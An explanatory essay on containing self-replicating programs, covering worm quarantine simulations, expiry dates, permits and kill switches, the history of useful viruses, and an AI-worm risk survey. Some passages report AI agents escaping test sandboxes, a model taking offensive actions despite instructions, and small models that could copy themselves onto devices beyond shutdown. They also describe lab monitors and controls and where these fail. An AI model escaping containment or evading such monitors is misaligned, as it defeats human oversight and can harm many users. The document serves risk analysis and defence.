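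Blocking the code itself gave defenders about two hours, because one alert was enough to stop every copy. Against a faster worm that made 1,000 attempts per second, they had to react within about two minutes, even with this method.

Those results assume that every machine takes part, which no real system achieves. When filters took two hours to react and surrounded the customer networks of 75% of the Internet's component networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. With filters at the 40 best-connected Internet providers, it reached less than 5% of them, because most traffic passes through a few large providers.

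If each copy of the worm made 100 infection attempts per second, even filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not keep it from infecting at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however fast the filters reacted. The filters covered 98.9% of the paths between those machines. Through the remaining 1.1%, each copy would still infect another machine about every three hours, fast enough for the number of copies to grow more than a thousandfold in a day.

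The simulations model an idealised worm, and nobody has tried such a quarantine across the whole Internet. Improvised quarantines during real outbreaks support the simulations' pessimistic results. During the Code Red outbreak, administrators blocked traffic by hand, which protected parts of the Internet but did not stop the worm. Operators blocked Slammer's traffic too late to limit its spread much.

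### Limits inside the program

A designer can also build limits into a self-replicating program. An expiry date makes every intact copy stop at a set time, if the machine's clock is right. This limits how long the program runs, but it limits the number of copies only if the date comes soon enough. If a program doubled every 26 minutes, as Code Red did, it would have to expire within four hours and 20 minutes of its release to stay below about 1,000 copies.

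A counter can limit the total number of copies, but not if it only counts how many each copy makes. If each copy may make three more, as with Stuxnet's limit of three computers per drive, the total can still grow without limit. Adding a limit of five generations caps the total at 364 copies, including the original.

Another design gives the original program 100 permits. The program spends one permit on each copy it makes and gives the copy some of the remaining permits. Copies use their permits the same way and cannot create new ones, so there can never be more than 100 copies besides the original, and the copies do not need to communicate. This guarantee fails if an error changes the number of permits or if somebody restores a machine from a backup, which could bring back permits that a copy had already spent.

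A kill switch, such as the stop signal for the Xerox worms, lets someone stop copies after release. The best-known case is WannaCry, a worm that began spreading on 12 May 2017, locking files on Windows computers and demanding payment. Each copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and quit if it received an answer. The address was unregistered until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered it the same day to track the worm. He learned only afterwards that this had stopped most of the spread.

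Whoever wrote WannaCry may have wanted a way to stop it, but they left the address unregistered, so anyone who read the code could stop the program by registering it. Hutchins thought the check was more likely a crude test for researchers' sandboxes, some of which answer every request, even to addresses that do not exist. A program that received an answer would quit to avoid being studied. The code would be the same for either purpose, so the intended one cannot be determined from it. The American and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea, which denied it, and nobody involved in writing the program has explained the check.

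The switch did not unlock files or protect machines that could not reach the address. It worked only while the address stayed online, and within days variants of the worm appeared that used a different address or did not have the check.

A designer who wants reliable control can make each copy stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue, whereas WannaCry kept running unless it received an answer. Copies that lost contact would then stop instead of running out of reach, though a network failure would also stop useful work. The developer of a closed AI model has similar control because it can cut off access.

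### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed in 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident relies on several barriers, so that a single failure should not let an agent out. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, behind one set of network controls at the sandbox and another for the wider group of computers. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can use, which most directly addresses the weakness in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its main security document, most of which dated from 2023.

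Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger sandboxes and added a monitor that blocks an attempt to escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now agree to:

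- block Internet access by default and verify this before every test,
- have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox,
- confirm that the task has a solution,
- tell the model which systems it may and may not touch, and monitor it throughout.

Having the model try to escape is a sensible check, but by the rule of three, 300 independent failed attempts would still be consistent with a 1% chance of escape per attempt. Clear instructions are not enough either. In July, Anthropic thought that explaining the limits would probably have kept its models off the Internet, but in later experiments it found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers made it clearer that the systems were real.

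Monitoring, like quarantine, depends on speed. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour would have been fast enough for the July attack, which took days to develop, but not for a program that doubled in number every few minutes. Anthropic's new monitor avoids the delay by acting first, but it can block only activity it recognises.

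There is little evidence yet that the changes work. OpenAI and Anthropic announced them in July and August 2026, too recently for the new controls to have much of a record. OpenAI replayed recorded runs from the incident and found that a reviewing model it already offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each, but this tested the model against a known attack. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through the company's sandbox software. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, none of which had led to harm outside. Anthropic's search is mildly encouraging about the sandboxes it already had, but provides little evidence about the new measures.

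The table sets out what each measure can guarantee and the main conditions.

| Measure | Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Complete isolation | Nothing leaks or spreads out | Nobody carries data or equipment across |
| Separate groups of users | A virus stays in one group | Nobody belongs to two groups |
| Process sandbox or container | The program reaches only what its permissions allow | The shared kernel and every reachable service are free of exploitable flaws |
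| Virtual machine | The same, without a shared kernel | The hypervisor, hardware and every reachable service are free of exploitable flaws |
| seL4 | Programs stay separate as specified, except for timing channels | The hardware, unverified code and configuration are correct |
| Throttle | A machine contacts new machines only slowly | To stop an outbreak, nearly every machine has one |
| Quarantine | In simulation, a worm like Code Red infects at most 1% of vulnerable machines | Filters recognise its code within two hours and cover nearly every path |
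| Expiry date | Copies stop on time | Clocks are right and the code is intact |
| Shared permits | The total number of copies has a ceiling | No error or backup adds permits |
| Kill switch | Copies stop on command | The signal reaches them and the code is intact |
| Monitoring | None, but it can shorten an incident | The monitor recognises the activity and someone can stop it in time |

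## Expert judgement on useful replicating programs and on AI worms

Some experts have argued that a self-replicating program with the right limits can do useful work, while others have argued that replication is never worth the risk. More recently, researchers have asked specialists how much damage worms might do if AI helped more people write them. There is little data on either question, so how much one can conclude depends largely on how reliable the experts are.

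### Cohen's useful viruses

Fred Cohen, who proved that no procedure can recognise every virus, thought that viruses could be useful. He offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus, but had not paid anyone when *Are There Good Viruses?* described the offer.

Vesselin Bontchev's *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994) describes two of Cohen's proposals. One was a virus that would save disk space by compressing the files it infected. The other was a program that would copy itself around a network and delete temporary files. It would run only on machines where somebody had placed a file with a particular name as an invitation. Each copy would record how much work it did and shut down if it did too little.

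Suppose 1,000 temporary files appear every hour and a copy has to delete at least ten an hour to survive. At most 100 copies can then survive. But this limit rises with the amount of work, so a fault that produced 100,000 temporary files an hour could support 10,000 copies.

### Bontchev's objections

Bontchev, then at the University of Hamburg, asked members of an online forum why they disliked the idea of a useful virus, and sorted their answers into 12 objections. The objection about control is partly about prediction, because a virus's author cannot know which machines it will reach and so cannot test it on all of them. The virus may even reach a kind of system that did not exist when the author wrote it.

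The table shows which objections remain when every machine's owner has agreed to run the program, as on a company's own network, and how Bontchev would answer them.

| Objection | With the owner's consent | Bontchev's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls where it spreads | Remains if copies can leave the network | Copy only to machines that have sent a signed invitation |
| Antivirus software raises false alarms | Remains | Identify the program with a digital signature |
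| It wastes resources | Remains | Run one small copy per machine |
| Bugs are hard to fix once copies have spread | Remains | Send signed updates and stop commands |
| It may disrupt other software | Remains, but the owner can check first | Never modify other programs |
| Ordinary software could do the same job | Remains | Use replication only where it helps |
| It changes people's data without permission | Disappears | Wait for an invitation |
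| Owners may lose technical support for altered software | Remains | Never modify other programs |
| Attackers could alter it to carry harmful code | Remains | Check signatures |
| It gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse | Remains | Condemn and prosecute harmful releases |
| Users lose trust in their machines | Mostly disappears | Show users what it did and let them remove it |
| People dislike anything called a virus | Remains | Call it something else |

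Consent answers only a few of the objections, but a useful purpose does not justify a replicating program without it. *Benevolent Worms* (Schneier on Security, 2008) argues that repairing other people's machines without their consent is wrong, even though many owners neglect repairs. *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea* (Seltzer, 2008) gives Welchia as the best-known attempt at a good worm.

A virus that asks for permission before each infection can cause delays. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that urgently needs to run a program while the virus waits for somebody to answer. Inviting the virus in advance avoids this delay.

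The hardest objection for Cohen to answer is that ordinary software could do the same job as a replicating program, because this applies even when everyone has agreed to the program and nothing goes wrong. For example, computers can already delete their own temporary files on a schedule. Using a program that copies itself from computer to computer to do this adds extra work and some security risks without any benefit.

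Bontchev did find that replication suits one task, keeping antivirus software up to date on thousands of company computers. When a computer logs in, the server's copy of the program checks the version on that computer and offers to install a newer one. Users who refuse cannot use the network. This program counts as a virus under Cohen's definition because it copies itself to other machines, although few users would call it one. Bontchev concluded that the two sides disagreed mainly because they defined viruses differently. In 2011, WeLiveSecurity's *the good virus white knight or red queen* observed that antivirus updates had come to work much as Bontchev proposed.

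This example also supports the sceptics, since it is safe largely because it hardly replicates. The server decides which machines receive a copy, and the copies do not need code to replicate themselves. The number of copies cannot exceed the number of computers that log in, so designers can predict it without an epidemic model.

The Xerox worms are better evidence for Cohen's view than Bontchev allows. Bontchev writes that they often got out of control overnight and that this forced the researchers to stop. Shoch and Hupp themselves describe one such night, after which they improved the controls and ran worms for weeks without a fault.

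### A survey about AI and worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated how much more damage worms would do if AI made them easier to write. The study covers worms that wipe, lock or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did.

They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is developing an "elite exploit". This is code that takes over a machine without any action by its user, gives the attacker at least administrator privileges, and works on more than ten million machines. American intelligence had developed the exploits behind WannaCry and NotPetya, and both attacks came within two months of a leak that made the exploits public.

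Halstead and Righetti asked people to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found a large improvement in AI, which would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers each develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By the survey's estimates, there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers, so between 2,500 and 25,000 people would gain this ability. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI models, which had no safeguards. For the baseline, they assumed that AI did not improve any further.

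The researchers invited 33 people, and 21 replied in July and August 2025. Eight were cybersecurity experts, two of whom completed only a shorter version of the survey. The other 13 were superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Four experts and 13 superforecasters took part in a second round that winter, which asked only about attackers' abilities and willingness.

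These are the median answers for 2026:

| | Baseline | With the assumed capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

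Halstead and Righetti consider the baseline damage figures implausibly high, at about ten times what past attacks suggest. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, an average of less than $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2025.

Very small probabilities of extreme damage can produce such high figures. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that damage in 2026 would be between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage. A probability of 0.01% would add only a tenth as much, but forecasters could not learn from experience which probability is closer to the truth.

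The researchers also multiplied the baseline chances of a $10 billion attack by an assumed cost of $10 billion to $100 billion. This gave a median expected damage of $2.4 billion for the experts (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million for the superforecasters ($110 million to $7.8 billion). These figures cover only the first major attack, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to account for most of the harm. How the question was asked therefore seems to have changed the answer by a factor of six to ten.

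### Building an estimate from its parts

Halstead and Righetti also divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiplied the chance that its members could launch a data-damaging worm within a year by the chance that at least one would be willing to. If pᵢ is the result for class i, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)

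Suppose only two classes matter, with a 10% and a 5% chance of an attack. The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. If an attack would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $1.45 billion.

This calculation treats the classes as independent, but one leaked exploit can equip several of them at once. In that case, years with no attacks and years with several are both more common than the formula implies.

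These estimates suggest that the assumed capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The researchers, experts and superforecasters broadly agreed on this scale but disagreed about which attackers would be responsible. They differed most over how willing states would be to attack and how capable attackers in the middle tiers were.

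### Disagreement over policy

The respondents also compared two policies with letting anyone download the model immediately. One was to keep the model closed and train it to refuse dangerous requests. The other was to give four software companies and three organisations that look for security flaws unrestricted access for four months before the public could download it. The median expert and superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk, but opinions differed widely on how much.

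Some respondents expected refusals to stop only less skilled attackers, because more skilled ones could bypass the safeguards or steal the model. Some doubted that four months was long enough to find and repair so many flaws, or thought that the eventual release would cancel most of the benefit.

Halstead and Righetti expect AI of this kind to increase the risk for between two weeks and three months after its release. It could help attackers write exploits and defenders write patches, but it would do less to get users to install the patches. The researchers consider the longer-term effect unclear, because developers could also use AI to remove flaws from new software before releasing it.

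### What these estimates can show

The survey is most useful for showing where informed people disagree and roughly how large they think the risk is, but it cannot give a precise probability. If six experts are chosen at random, there is about a 3% chance that all their answers will fall on the same side of the median for experts in general, so the range from the lowest to the highest answer is roughly a 95% interval for that median. That calculation assumes a random sample, but Halstead and Righetti recruited people who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

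There are also too few past attacks to check the answers against. By Halstead and Righetti's estimates, only one attack since 2009, NotPetya, has cost $10 billion. One such event in 16 years is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual chance of about 0.2% to 29%. Both groups' baselines fall within that range, so the record cannot show which is better.

Events in 2026 also cannot show that either forecast was right, whether or not a major worm appears that year. The baseline forecast assumed that AI would stop improving, but it continued to improve. The other forecast assumed the result of an imaginary study.

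The tripling of the risk is also weaker evidence than it would be if the respondents had reached it independently, because they had all first read a 16-page version of the report. That version left out the researchers' own estimates, but it could still have led the respondents to think about the problem in the same way.

The study's forecasts of when AI would reach the assumed capability have begun to look too late. According to the study's summary, the median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for a set of browser flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos, which followed within months, produced them 181 times. The researchers could not rule out that a freely downloadable model of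 that standard, without safeguards, would meet their definition. A mistake about timing is a reason for caution about the same people's other forecasts, though it does not show that their damage estimates are wrong.

### Attacks and accidents

The survey is mainly about people who would choose to launch a destructive worm. Its calculation depends on their willingness to launch one, so it does not count accidental releases. It also excludes worms that rewrite themselves after release and worms that do harm only by flooding networks, as Slammer did. Of the 17 major worms in the historical data that Halstead and Righetti used, only four damaged data.

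Accidents still affect the estimates indirectly. Halstead and Righetti think that much of NotPetya's damage may have been accidental, and respondents thought less skilled attackers were more likely to cause massive damage by mistake. Marcus Hutchins has suggested, based on flaws in WannaCry's code, that it escaped before its authors meant to release it. If so, one of the two attacks behind the historical estimate began as an accident. But nobody asked the respondents how often a worm would exceed its author's limits, so their answers cannot be used to estimate this.

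### Small models on household devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that small AI models might be only "months away" from being able to copy themselves across televisions, ovens and other connected devices (CBS News, *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*, 2026). The warning concerned cheap models that anyone can obtain, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). Such copies would not depend on a developer's servers, so there would be "no centralized point to shut off". Anthropic also described such a program as "challenging to shut down" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

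The experiments demonstrated less than was forecast. The security company Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) explains that Anthropic ran controlled tests on cheap Android TV boxes, with different models in different roles. The models included small ones such as Qwen3.5-9B, but also Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which is far too large to run on such a box. Success with its help would not show that small models could succeed alone. Anthropic did not demonstrate a fully autonomous worm spreading among real users' devices.

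Experts had already raised doubts about an earlier replication study. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one of them, Watkins, said that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly copy itself because it needs too many resources. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would also attract attention. Watkins was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up attacks they already make.

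These objections are weaker for small models, which take only minutes to copy, and for home networks, which few households monitor the way companies do. But a device must have enough memory to run the model, and many cheap ones do not.

A model that could copy itself would cause an outbreak only if its reproduction number also exceeded one. Anthropic's warning is about when models will be able to copy themselves. A forecast of how far they would spread would also need estimates of how quickly a copy takes over another suitable device and how long it lasts before somebody resets its device.

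Anthropic also sells access to closed models, which compete with the free ones it warned about. That is a reason to test the warning independently, but not to dismiss it.
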